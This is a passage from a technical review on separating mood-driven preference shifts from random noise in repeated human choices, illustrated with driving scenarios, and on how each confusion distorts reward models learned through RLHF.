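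*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that anonymous comparisons do not reveal the population's average reward either. Under the noisy-rational model, people choose A over B about 63% of the time if A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's for everyone. They choose A about as often if its reward is 4 higher for half of them and 1 lower for the rest, although the average difference is then 1.5.

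### Disagreement with others and with oneself

Researchers can measure the persistent component by asking some people the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, equals τ/2.

To see why, let p be the probability that a particular person chooses A. It may differ from person to person, and we write E for an average over people. If that person answers twice independently, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over everybody, this is

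disagreement within a person = 2E[p] − 2E[p²]

Two people picked at random each choose A with probability E[p], so their answers differ with probability

disagreement between people = 2E[p] − 2(E[p])²

Subtracting the within-person rate from the between-person rate gives 2(E[p²] − (E[p])²), which is twice the variance of p. On the scale from −1 to +1, a person's average answer is 2p − 1, and doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four. So τ is four times the variance of p, and the difference between the two disagreement rates is τ/2.

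Suppose 70% of answers favour A, so two people disagree 42% of the time. If people contradict themselves on 12% of repeats, the difference is 30 percentage points and τ is 0.6. If they contradict themselves 42% of the time, τ is zero, and stable differences between people explain none of the disagreement.

Repeating a question cannot distinguish people who answer at random from people who have no preference, because both groups contradict themselves half the time. To tell them apart, researchers have to let people decline to choose.

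| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees on a repeat | People decline when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a momentary preference, but it varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The option to decline gives a direct measure of α but not of τ, so the first two populations look the same without repeats. Only repeats and the option to decline together determine all three numbers.

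Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated populations, using 512 ordinary answers per question and at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to decline. The task was to decide whether to average out the disagreement, learn separate preferences for different people, or ask further questions. Ordinary comparisons alone did little better than chance, and only the combination of all three kinds of data reliably led to the right decision in all three cases. These populations were far from the boundaries between the decisions. When τ and α may be as close as 0.1 to a boundary, their formula for a 95% guarantee on one question requires about 15,300 repeated pairs, 61,300 ordinary answers and 960 answers with an option to decline. Such guarantees are usually conservative, but they show that measuring abstention takes far fewer answers than measuring persistent disagreement.

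The method also requires each person's repeated answers to be independent of each other. People who remember their earlier answer and repeat it violate this assumption. Suppose everyone answers at random, but on 40% of repeats they copy their earlier answer. They contradict themselves 30% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula gives τ = 0.4 even though nobody has a stable preference.

People who consistently disagree may not hold different values. They may, for example, understand the question differently. Declining to choose is also ambiguous, because someone may find the options equally good, find them impossible to compare, or be unwilling to answer.

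### People who change modes between repeats

Saravanan and colleagues assume that each person has a stable type. Their model allows for noise around that type but not for a person who moves between two sets of preferences.

In a hypothetical population of identical drivers, each is calm half the time and hurried half the time. They choose the cautious option 82% of the time when calm and 18% when hurried. If researchers repeat the question a month later, each driver's mode is effectively independent of what it was the first time. Drivers therefore contradict themselves 50% of the time, as often as they disagree with one another. The formula gives τ = 0, and a researcher would treat the disagreement as noise and average it out, even though each driver has clear preferences at any given moment.

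If the researchers instead repeat the question after a minute, while each driver is still in the same mode, drivers contradict themselves only 30% of the time. Different drivers still disagree 50% of the time, so the formula gives τ = 0.4. The researchers might conclude that the population contains two kinds of driver with different preferences, although all the drivers are alike.

The persistent component therefore measures whatever stays the same between the two answers. Over a short interval, that includes passing modes as well as lasting differences between people, but over a long one mainly the lasting differences remain. If τ falls as the interval grows, this could be because modes have passed or because people remember their earlier answers less well.

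### Why two linked answers are not enough

Researchers can learn more by keeping each person's answers together and in order. In the experiments on mice, the order of the trials revealed hidden states that could not be seen in average performance. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) examines how many linked choices researchers need when each choice comes from one of several unobserved types.

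They show that three are generically enough, provided the types differ sufficiently in what they might choose, and that two are not. Counting again suggests why. With two types and three yes-or-no questions, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are each type's rate of answering yes to each question and the share of one type. Two questions give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

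The types can be different people or, as Kops and colleagues note, one person's states at different times. The table applies the result to a driver who answers the same question two or three times within one mode. In every row, the driver chooses caution half the time overall.

| Explanation | Both of two answers are cautious | All three answers are cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 13% |
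| Half the time in a mode that chooses caution 82% of the time, half in one that does so 18% of the time | 35% | 28% |
| 30% of the time in a mode that chooses caution 99% of the time, 70% in one that does so 29% of the time | 35% | 30% |

From two answers, the researcher can tell that something persists, because the driver repeats the cautious answer more often than chance would predict. Identifying which two modes are responsible requires a third answer. The difference in that answer is only two or three percentage points, so the researcher would need many sequences.

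Kops and colleagues' theorem requires that all the choices in a sequence come from the same mode and that, once we know the mode, one answer doesn't affect another. It therefore doesn't cover a driver whose mode changes partway through the sequence.

### Recording what others did

Recording the context can help separate modes from noise. In the earlier example, the driver chose the cautious option 35% of the time after another car cut in and 65% of the time after one gave way, a reversal that carelessness alone could not produce.

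A single reward function that includes the other driver's conduct could also produce this reversal. To distinguish it from modes, a researcher could ask the driver two questions after each encounter. With a single function, the answers after a cut-off are independent, so both are cautious 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If the driver stays in one mode for both questions, both are cautious 20% of the time, because a cautious first answer suggests the driver is calm, which makes a second cautious answer more likely. The researcher would have to collect these pairs from one person over many encounters, since a group with different fixed preferences could produce the same result.

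Questions with very large differences in reward also help distinguish the mode model from a single reward function. Under the mode model, the driver is hurried after 73% of cut-offs, so when the modes strongly disagree about two options, the driver chooses the assertive one at most about 73% of the time, however large the difference. With a single reward function, the rate approaches 100% as the difference grows. Frequent lapses of attention would also keep the rate below 100%, but they would cause errors even on questions that both modes answer alike, such as whether to avoid a crash.

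The context can replace the third linked choice. Suppose a researcher randomly shows a viewer either a rude or a courteous driver, then asks two fixed questions. If the demonstration affects the answers only by changing the viewer's mode, and the mode lasts through both questions, the demonstration and the two answers are three separate clues to that mode. The mathematics of three linked choices then applies, and the two modes are generically identifiable.

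### The case that remains unproved

The hierarchical queries in the driving study are similar in that each has a demonstration followed by two comparisons, but they break two of these conditions. The viewer's mode can change between the comparisons, and the second pair of videos continues whichever trajectory the viewer chose in the first. The second answer can therefore depend on the first answer as well as on the mode.

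The version that Basu and colleagues implemented has a further limitation. It makes the next mode depend only on the most recent trajectory, so once we know which trajectory the viewer chose, the second answer tells us nothing more about the mode behind the first. The probability of the two answers is then simply a product:

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁ given the demonstration) × P(a₂ given the first chosen trajectory)

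In the earlier example, the probability that the driver makes a cautious choice and then an assertive one is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 23%, which matches the sum over all four sequences of modes. Under these assumptions, the linked answers provide no more information about the modes than two separate comparisons with recorded contexts would. Linking them would add information if modes tended to persist, but the designer would then have to know how persistent they are or estimate it from the same answers.

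None of these theorems establishes whether two modes are identifiable from such queries. Zhang and colleagues' result covers data without recorded context, Myers and colleagues' requires rankings, and Kops and colleagues' requires a type that stays fixed. Basu and colleagues' simulations recovered the correct weights for the users they tested, which suggests that identification is possible for at least some weights. A proof would have to show that, apart from specified exceptions, no other combination of reward and transition weights predicts the same answers.

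## Experiments that would tell a shift from noise

Researchers could ask the same person to choose between the same two manoeuvres several times while randomly varying how another driver behaves. This would show whether people's answers differ more when the other driver's behaviour changes than when it stays the same.

### The same question after two encounters

Suppose a viewer watches a video of a drive, seen from the passenger seat of an automated car. Another car either cuts in or gives way, at random. The video then jumps to a later stretch of road, where the viewer's car has the same speed, position and surrounding traffic whichever encounter came before. The viewer watches two continuations to the end, one cautious and one assertive, and chooses the one they would rather ride in.

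The jump matters because a car that cuts in also leaves less room. Without the jump, a viewer with constant preferences might want to brake after one encounter and not after the other. The car that cut in should also be gone after the jump, or the viewer might choose the assertive continuation just to retaliate against its driver. A second version of the experiment could keep the car in view to measure retaliation separately.

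The viewer answers the same question several times after each kind of encounter. For experiments on gambles, Birnbaum and Wan (*MARTER*, 2020) recommend asking each question at least twice per session, mixing in similar filler questions and varying the positions of the options. Varying the positions also keeps a habit of pressing the left button from being mistaken for a preference.

### Disagreement within and across contexts

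Let p₁ be the probability that the viewer chooses the cautious continuation after a courteous encounter, and p₂ the probability after a cut-off. If errors are independent, two answers from the first context differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two from the second with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of these is

disagreement within contexts = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

One answer from each context differ with probability

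disagreement across contexts = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂², so

across − within = (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the viewer chooses caution 80% of the time after courtesy and 40% after a cut-off. Answers from different contexts disagree 56% of the time. Answers from the same context disagree 32% of the time after courtesy and 48% after a cut-off, or 40% on average. The difference, 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16, is the square of the 0.4 gap between the two rates of choosing caution. This formula is closely related to Saravanan and colleagues' theorem on persistent disagreement, with contexts in place of people.

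For one viewer, comparing 80% with 40% directly is simpler and also shows the direction of the change. Disagreement rates are more useful for groups because changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose a cut-off makes half the viewers angry, and they go from choosing caution 80% of the time to 40%, while it makes the other half nervous, and they go from 40% to 80%. The group chooses caution 60% of the time in both contexts, but the difference in disagreement is still 0.16.

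Researchers should estimate the shift by counting disagreements between separate answers instead of squaring the difference between the observed shares. Someone who answers at random four times in each context will usually have different shares in the two contexts by chance. For such a person, the squared difference averages 0.125 although nothing has changed, while the estimate based on disagreements averages zero.

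### What a difference means

A difference above zero shows that the context affects answers, but not that it affects preferences. If the viewer's rate falls from 80% to 60%, they may want caution as much as before but answer less carefully after being cut off. If it falls to 40%, symmetric noise cannot fully explain the drop, because under O'Donoghue and colleagues' one-half condition, a stable preference keeps both rates on the same side of 50%. The viewer's ordering of the two continuations has reversed, either because their preference changed or because it always depended on how others behave.

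Health researchers have a similar problem when they compare preferences between groups. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns that groups can appear to have different preferences when they differ only in how consistently they decide.

To help explain a fall from 80% to 60%, researchers can add a second comparison in which the viewer usually prefers the assertive option, much as Bruhin and colleagues varied the price of helping. The table shows how often the viewer chooses caution.

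| Comparison | After courtesy | After a cut-off, if answers are only noisier | After a cut-off, if the viewer wants more assertive driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer usually prefers caution | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Viewer usually prefers assertiveness | 20% | 40% | 9% |

Noise moves both rates towards 50%, while a stronger taste for assertive driving lowers both. The last column assumes that the reward gap changes by the same amount in both comparisons, but only the direction of the change matters.

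### How many answers the test needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a difference between p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers they need in each context is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from those two error rates.

| Rates of choosing caution | Answers per context to detect a difference | Answers per context to show a reversal |
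|---|---|---|
| 65% and 35% | about 40 | about 110 |
| 55% and 45% | about 390 | about 1,030 |

The last column is higher because a reversal requires each rate to differ reliably from 50%, not just from the other rate.

One person could give 40 answers per context in an hour if each encounter and question took 45 seconds. But people who rated the same photograph more than about four times began to answer at random, so researchers would do better to use several comparisons, spread over several sessions.

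Researchers could also recruit more people, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number of answers needed. If different people see each context, the usual correction multiplies that number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so a context that would need 40 independent answers needs 148, or about 15 people.

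If each person is tested in both contexts, lasting differences between people cancel out. People may still differ in how strongly they react to being cut off, so we would learn little about drivers in general by testing a few people many times.

### Memory, lingering moods and time

Viewers who copy remembered answers would distort this test too. If they copy within a context but not across contexts, the difference is above zero even when their preferences haven't shifted. If they also copy across contexts, a real shift becomes harder to detect. Filler questions and changes to the scenery and the colour of the cars help reduce copying.

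Moods can also carry over from one encounter to the next. In the simulator experiments, anger lasted through an entire neutral drive. If the viewer is still angry when giving 30% of their answers after courteous encounters, their rate in that context falls from 80% to 68%, and the difference in disagreement falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

Researchers can reduce carry-over by using only one kind of encounter per day, but then day-to-day changes in a person's preferences can look like effects of the encounters. Birnbaum and Wan report that people reverse fewer of their preferences between blocks of questions that are close together in time. Suppose a viewer chooses caution 90% of the time on half of all days and 10% on the rest, for reasons unrelated to other drivers. Two answers disagree 18% of the time if they come from the same day and 50% if they come from different days. With only one day for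 each kind of encounter, the disagreement rate would average 32 percentage points higher between kinds than within them, even though the encounters had no effect.

The experiment therefore needs several days of each kind, in random order. Researchers can then compare how often answers differ between two days with the same context and between two days with different contexts. In this example, both rates are 50%, which correctly shows no effect of context.

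### People who mix their answers on purpose

Some people may give different answers because they want to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to make the same choices between lotteries three times. When other questions came between the repeats, 90% of participants changed their answer on at least one question. When the repeats came in a row and the researchers announced them beforehand, 71% still did so. Of those who changed their answers between consecutive repeats, 79% said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. In a separate short experiment on dividing money between participants, 42% changed their answers.

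Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency in their data was deliberate. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the assumption that preferences don't change randomly between consecutive repeats.

*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion. Agranov and Ortoleva had found inconsistency almost only in "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. The paper points out that the lotteries' average payoffs differed by at most $7.25 in these questions and by at least $15 in the easy ones, so people may simply have made more errors when the options were close.

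In one experiment, 103 people made each of 37 choices between two lotteries four times, then picked an explicit mixture of the two. The mixtures did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In another experiment, 165 of 221 people never paid for a coin flip to decide for them. So even if people want to mix their answers when the option is obvious, that may not be why they are inconsistent across widely spaced repeats.

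Deliberate mixing would violate the assumption of independent errors. If a viewer answers twice in each context and deliberately chooses each option once, their answers always disagree within a context but disagree only half the time across contexts. Subtracting the within-context rate from the across-context rate gives −0.5. If the answers were independent, this difference would be a square and could not be negative, so a reliably negative result shows that they aren't independent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that announcing the repeats may also suggest that the researchers want varied answers, so the driving experiment should space its repeats and leave them unannounced.

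### Separating changed preferences from errors

Repeating the same choice within a session lets researchers estimate how often people make errors and how often their preferences change. In "true-and-error" models, a person has one true preference throughout a session but may have a different one in the next. Birnbaum (2013) traces these models back to Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 error model in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*.

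Let p be the share of sessions in which the viewer truly prefers caution, and e the probability that an answer misreports the preference. If the viewer answers the same question twice in a session, then

P(cautious twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

The second formula does not contain p, so the rate at which viewers contradict themselves within a session gives the error rate, provided errors are less common than correct answers. The overall share of cautious answers then gives p:

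p = (share of cautious answers − e) / (1 − 2e)

In Birnbaum's example, p is 0.63 and e is 0.11. The person chooses the option 60% of the time and chooses it both times in 50% of sessions, compared with the 36% expected if the answers were independent.

This helps with the ambiguous fall from 80% to 60%. The table shows two sets of invented results with the same fall.

| Explanation and context | Cautious answers | Contradictions within a session | Error rate | Sessions with a true preference for caution |
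|---|---|---|---|---|
| More errors: after courtesy | 80% | 32% | 20% | 100% |
| More errors: after a cut-off | 60% | 48% | 40% | 100% |
| Changed preferences: after courtesy | 80% | 18% | 10% | 88% |
| Changed preferences: after a cut-off | 60% | 18% | 10% | 63% |

There is evidence that people's preferences between gambles change from session to session. Birnbaum describes earlier experiments in which some people reversed all 20 choices between two blocks of questions. If each choice had a fixed probability and the answers were independent, the chance of a complete reversal between any given pair of blocks would be at most about one in a million. These reversals do not show that other people's behaviour causes such changes.

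A mood that comes and goes within a session would look like error in this model. But if anger builds up over a session, viewers will switch from caution to assertiveness more often than the other way round. The simplest version of the model predicts that both switches are equally common, so researchers could reject that version if they found this imbalance. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the method's assumptions, and concluded that the method is robust to certain violations.

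### Response times

The one-half condition can fail when noise is skewed. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell* how skew can arise naturally. In their example, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 5% chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain unit 60% of the time. But when they prefer the lottery, they tend to prefer it strongly, so the lottery has the higher utility on average. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the certain unit has the higher average utility.

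Their solution is to record how long each choice takes. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so quick answers suggest strong preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a viewer prefers caution on average, whatever the shape of the noise, if

p × F_cautious(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_assertive(t) for every time t

Here p is the share of cautious answers, and each F is the share of that kind of answer given by time t. At every t, at least as many cautious answers as assertive ones must have been given. Both viewers in the table choose caution 12 times out of 20.

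| Answers given within | First viewer: cautious | First viewer: assertive | Second viewer: cautious | Second viewer: assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 seconds | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 seconds | 11 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Any time | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

With enough data of this kind, we could conclude that the first viewer prefers caution. We couldn't tell with this method what the second viewer prefers, because they choose assertiveness less often but faster, which may mean they want it more strongly when they want it at all. To show a reversal in the driving experiment, researchers would need data that establish a preference for caution in one context and for assertiveness in the other.

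Economists have already looked for reversals this way. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues asked 115 students in Zurich to make each of 18 choices between lotteries 11 times. Some of the questions were related. For example, one offered 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs, and another offered a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. The second question divides both probabilities by four, so under the standard theory of expected utility, people should make the same choice in both. Many people instead take the certain money in the first and the riskier lottery in the second, and other economists had argued that noise could explain this.

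The method gave a verdict for 89% of the students' preferences. In one set of questions, 61% of the students with verdicts on both questions preferred the riskier lottery when neither option was certain, but only 9% did when the safer option was certain. The researchers conclude that noise cannot explain the reversals. But in three other data sets, the method gave no verdict in 23% to 43% of cases. It also needs repeated answers from each person, and with only 11 answers per question, chance can affect the estimated response times.

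*Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) also uses response times to compare how strongly different groups prefer something, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to help train reward models.

In the driving experiment, irritated viewers might answer everything faster. That alone would not matter, because researchers can apply the condition to each context separately. But a viewer might be hurried for only some of the answers in a context. Hurried viewers may both choose the assertive option and press the button quickly, so their speed would not show that they want it strongly. Response times could then mislead researchers in the very case that the mode-dependent view describes.

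### Intentions, expectations and mood

Researchers could add a third kind of encounter, in which the other car cuts in by accident or has no driver. For example, the car could swerve to avoid a fallen branch, or it could be a visibly empty shuttle. If viewers' answers change after a rude cut-in but not after one of these, they are probably responding to the driver's intentions. But a branch in the road may also make driving seem more dangerous. Viewers may also blame the company that runs the shuttle, or react to the shuttle out of habit, as some people may have done with computer partners in public goods games. If answers change equally after both kinds of cut-in, the cause could still be a mood, since accidents can be irritating too.

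Being cut off may also lead viewers to expect worse driving from everyone else. Researchers could check this by asking viewers how likely each continuation is to end in a collision. But viewers might give answers that justify the choice they have just made, and the question may make them more cautious. Asking only a random half of the viewers would show whether the question affects their later choices.

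The experiment should also measure viewers' mood, which Basu and colleagues' study did not do. Asking viewers how angry they are may reveal the experiment's purpose, so researchers should ask only some of them or wait until the end of a session. The main analysis should include all viewers, not just those who became angry. People who anger easily may like assertive driving anyway, so comparing only them with everyone in the courteous condition would undo the benefit of random assignment.

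### Predicting held-out answers

Another approach is to fit several models to some of the sessions and see which one best predicts the rest. For the driving experiment, the main candidates are a single reward function that ignores others' conduct, a single reward function with conduct as a feature, and a model with hidden modes. A more flexible model nearly always fits the original data better, so the models have to be compared on answers that were not used to fit them.

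In the earlier example with a calm and a hurried mode, the driver chose caution 35% of the time after a cut-off. Suppose researchers ask the driver two questions after each cut-off and the mode lasts through both. The table shows what each model predicts for the second answer.

| Model | Caution after a cautious first answer | Caution after an assertive first answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function, ignoring conduct | 50% | 50% |
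| Conduct as a feature | 35% | 35% |
| Hidden modes | 58% | 23% |

The first model predicts 50% because it pools cut-offs with courteous encounters. If the driver really has hidden modes, the model with hidden modes predicts each second answer better than the model with conduct as a feature, by about 0.09 bits on average. After 100 cut-offs, it would typically assign the whole set of second answers a probability about 400 times higher.

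All of these answers should come from one person, or the models should allow for lasting differences between people. When each person gives few answers, researchers may have to pool similar people, as Bruhin and colleagues did by grouping people into three types.

Researchers should also test the models on kinds of situation they weren't fitted to. For example, they could fit the models to cut-offs and courteous encounters, then predict drivers' choices after a long delay at roadworks, where no other driver has behaved badly. A reward function that includes only others' conduct predicts no change, while a model in which any frustration can trigger the hurried mode predicts more assertive choices. But if researchers add delay to the reward function after seeing the results, the two models become hard to distinguish again.

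### Which results would favour which view

The table assumes that the researchers have randomised the encounters, spaced the repeats equally within and across contexts, and collected enough answers.

| Result | View it favours | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers disagree no more across contexts than within them, although the mood check shows anger | Stable preference with noisy answers | The two continuations may have been too similar |
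| After a cut-off, rates in all comparisons move towards 50% without crossing it | Stable preference with noisier answers | Small changes in preference may be hidden |
| Rates cross 50%, calm viewers who imagine a cut-off give the same answers, and one answer doesn't help predict the next | Stable preference that takes others' conduct into account | Brief moods may pass before the next question |
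| Rates cross 50%, answers from the same session cluster, and a delay at roadworks has the same effect | Mode-dependent preference | A fixed function that includes mood predicts the same choices |
| Answers cluster by session but do not depend on the encounter | Mode-dependent preference, with modes that have other causes | Viewers may remember and repeat earlier answers |
| Rates cross 50%, but only among viewers who now expect more collisions | Stable preference with changed expectations | Viewers may state beliefs that justify their choices |

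## What a learned reward function gets wrong under each mistake

A system that learns from people's answers usually has no such experiment, so its designers have to decide how to treat unexplained reversals. If they treat a real shift as noise, the system learns a single compromise for situations in which people want different things. The opposite mistake makes the system learn context-dependent preferences that people don't have, and act on them.

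Much of the research on these mistakes concerns language models. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward function to their choices, and train the language model to produce responses that this function scores highly. They call the fitted function a reward model and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Treating a real shift as noise

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. This includes a rater's mood and identity. It also includes random error, which the paper represents as an unseen variable that raises or lowers the value of each option.

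Given unlimited comparisons of every pair of options, a standard reward model provably ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose an automated car needs to move into a lane beside a truck. Its passenger is calm half the time and hurried the other half, and always answers according to their current mood.

| Option | Rank when calm | Rank when hurried | How often it beats another option |
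|---|---|---|---|
| Drop back behind the truck | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Wait smoothly beside the truck | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Wait beside the truck, braking repeatedly | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Overtake the truck | 4 | 1 | 50% |

The reward model gives smooth waiting the highest score, so the car stays beside the truck, even though waiting there is never the passenger's first choice. Smooth waiting wins only because the researchers also asked about jerky waiting, a worse version of it. If they leave jerky waiting out of the comparisons, the remaining three options tie at 50%.

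Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit of value and the other 20% better off by 20. The average user gains 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour omitting the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Likewise, a rare mood in which a passenger wants something badly would have little influence. This may be desirable if the passenger is furious, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

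Ordinary noise does less damage because the reward model still ranks the options by their average value, provided the noise affects every option independently and in the same way and its distribution is not too unusual. Modes don't affect options independently or in the same way, since being hurried raises the value of assertive options and lowers the value of cautious ones.

These theorems assume unlimited data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and must fit a function that generalises across prompts, which obscures the Borda rule in practice.

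### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose estimating a range of values for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on conversations in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no record of which standard applied.

They measured what share of the variation in value the responses themselves explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A version that described the ranges differently gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. The lower share for the combined data suggests that some context is missing, but the numbers depend heavily on the method. Random error would also lower them, so we cannot tell from them whether a rater's values have shifted.

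A designer can still use the ranges without knowing their cause. On prompts written to elicit harmful content, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. With the second version, this fell to 13% when the researchers used a value near the bottom of each response's estimated range as its score. The second version was nearly as accurate on helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the standard model.

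### Supplying the context

If designers know the context, they can make it an input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, prove that the error in an estimated reward gap is at most the sum of the error from misjudging what people prefer in each context and the error from misjudging how likely each context is.

In the earlier example, the cautious option leads by 1.5 when the driver is calm and trails by 1.5 when the driver is hurried. After a cut-off, the driver is hurried 73% of the time, so the average gap is 0.27 × 1.5 − 0.73 × 1.5 = −0.69. If a system uses the correct gap for each mood but treats the moods as equally likely, it estimates an average gap of zero, and the error comes entirely from the wrong mood probabilities.

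To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of responses came with two contexts, and a different response was better in each. Without the context, the models did about as well as chance. One existing reward model chose correctly 87% of the time when given a sentence describing what mattered. After further training that included such reversals, its accuracy rose to 98.5%, about the same as the 97% people scored on a sample of 100.

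Giving a reward model the context does not guarantee that the context will affect its scores. When the researchers added an instruction to rate poor responses higher, another reward model still agreed with people's ordinary preferences 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction.

Pitis and colleagues also inferred user profiles from earlier answers. For five invented users, average accuracy rose from 53% with no profile to 76% with a profile inferred from 32 answers, compared with 80% with the true profile. But GPT-4 Turbo produced these users' answers, and each profile stayed constant. A passenger whose mood changes over the 32 answers has no single profile to infer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few answers, and assumes one reward function per type of person.

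### Treating noise as a shift

A system that looks for context effects can mistake noise for them. Suppose a driver always prefers caution but chooses it only 70% of the time because of noise. The system records five answers after each of ten kinds of encounter, such as a cut-off or a delay at roadworks. The chance that most of the five answers favour assertiveness is 16% for any one kind of encounter, and 83% for at least one of the ten. The system would then drive assertively after any kind of encounter where this happened, although the driver never wants it to.

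More data would solve this problem unless the errors follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study errors whose probability depends on features of the options. In one of their examples, a viewer overlooks a football that is barely visible. Similarly, people who often miss motorcycles in heavy traffic will seem to care less about keeping their distance from them there. A method that fits modes could learn a "heavy traffic" mode with a lower weight on closeness, and the car would then drive closer to motorcycles in the conditions where people often miss them.

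Li and colleagues trained three simulated robots on comparisons of clips by a scripted teacher whose true preferences they knew. They reversed 10% to 40% of the teacher's answers, either uniformly or in ways that depended on the clips. For example, some errors were more likely when two clips were similar, and others when the reward model was uncertain. They then applied RIME, a leading method for removing noise, which treats an answer as suspect if it conflicts strongly with the reward model's predictions.

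With 10% of answers reversed, the robots did worse under patterned errors than under uniform ones in 83% of comparisons, though many differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Some of the larger differences appeared at higher error rates. With 40% reversed, a simulated running robot averaged 309 points under uniform errors but about zero when the errors were concentrated on similar clips that the reward model was uncertain about. Methods with no explicit way of removing noise often did better than RIME, which has one.

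Patterned errors sometimes did less harm than uniform ones. A small AI model that compared images of a pole-balancing task got 46% of its comparisons wrong, yet a system trained on those comparisons scored −201. With uniform errors at the same rate, the score was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved similar images, where choosing the wrong one matters less. None of the teachers in these experiments were people, so the results do not show how often human errors follow such patterns.

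### Corrections that could erase a shift

Removing noise can cause the first mistake again. If a driver's values really change after another car cuts them off, their new answers will conflict with a reward model fitted mostly to answers given while calm. A filter like RIME's may then discard or reverse the new answers.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid crude filtering by estimating a separate error rate for each response. They converted ratings of single responses to "good" or "bad", kept 5% of these labels clean, and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between responses. Their method estimates how often people mark a good response bad and a bad one good, and uses these rates to infer the true labels. It adjusts the rates until the responses and their inferred labels together resemble the clean data. They then train the reward model using a formula that corrects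 for the estimated errors.

The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained in three datasets. A value of 1 means the method predicted the labels perfectly, and a negative value means it did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
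| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate error rates clearly helped, but Pan and colleagues had created the errors and knew the true labels. Errors are harder to identify in their example of natural noise, where one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They count a rater who prefers empathy as mistaken if the "true preference" favours practical help, but that rater may want something different.

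Suppose viewers approve of a cautious drive 90% of the time when calm but 60% after a cut-off, because they now want something more assertive. If all the clean labels come from calm viewers, the method could estimate that provoked viewers wrongly reject a third of the drives they like. It would then correct their approval rate to 0.6 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.9, the same as when calm, and erase the real change in preference. Clean labels can therefore separate noise from preference only if they come from every context that matters.

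### The rater's situation is also a context

The question raters are asked, the screen they see and the training they receive can all affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle earns and loses points. They taught every participant the scoring rules, so what counted as a good outcome stayed the same. Participants then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

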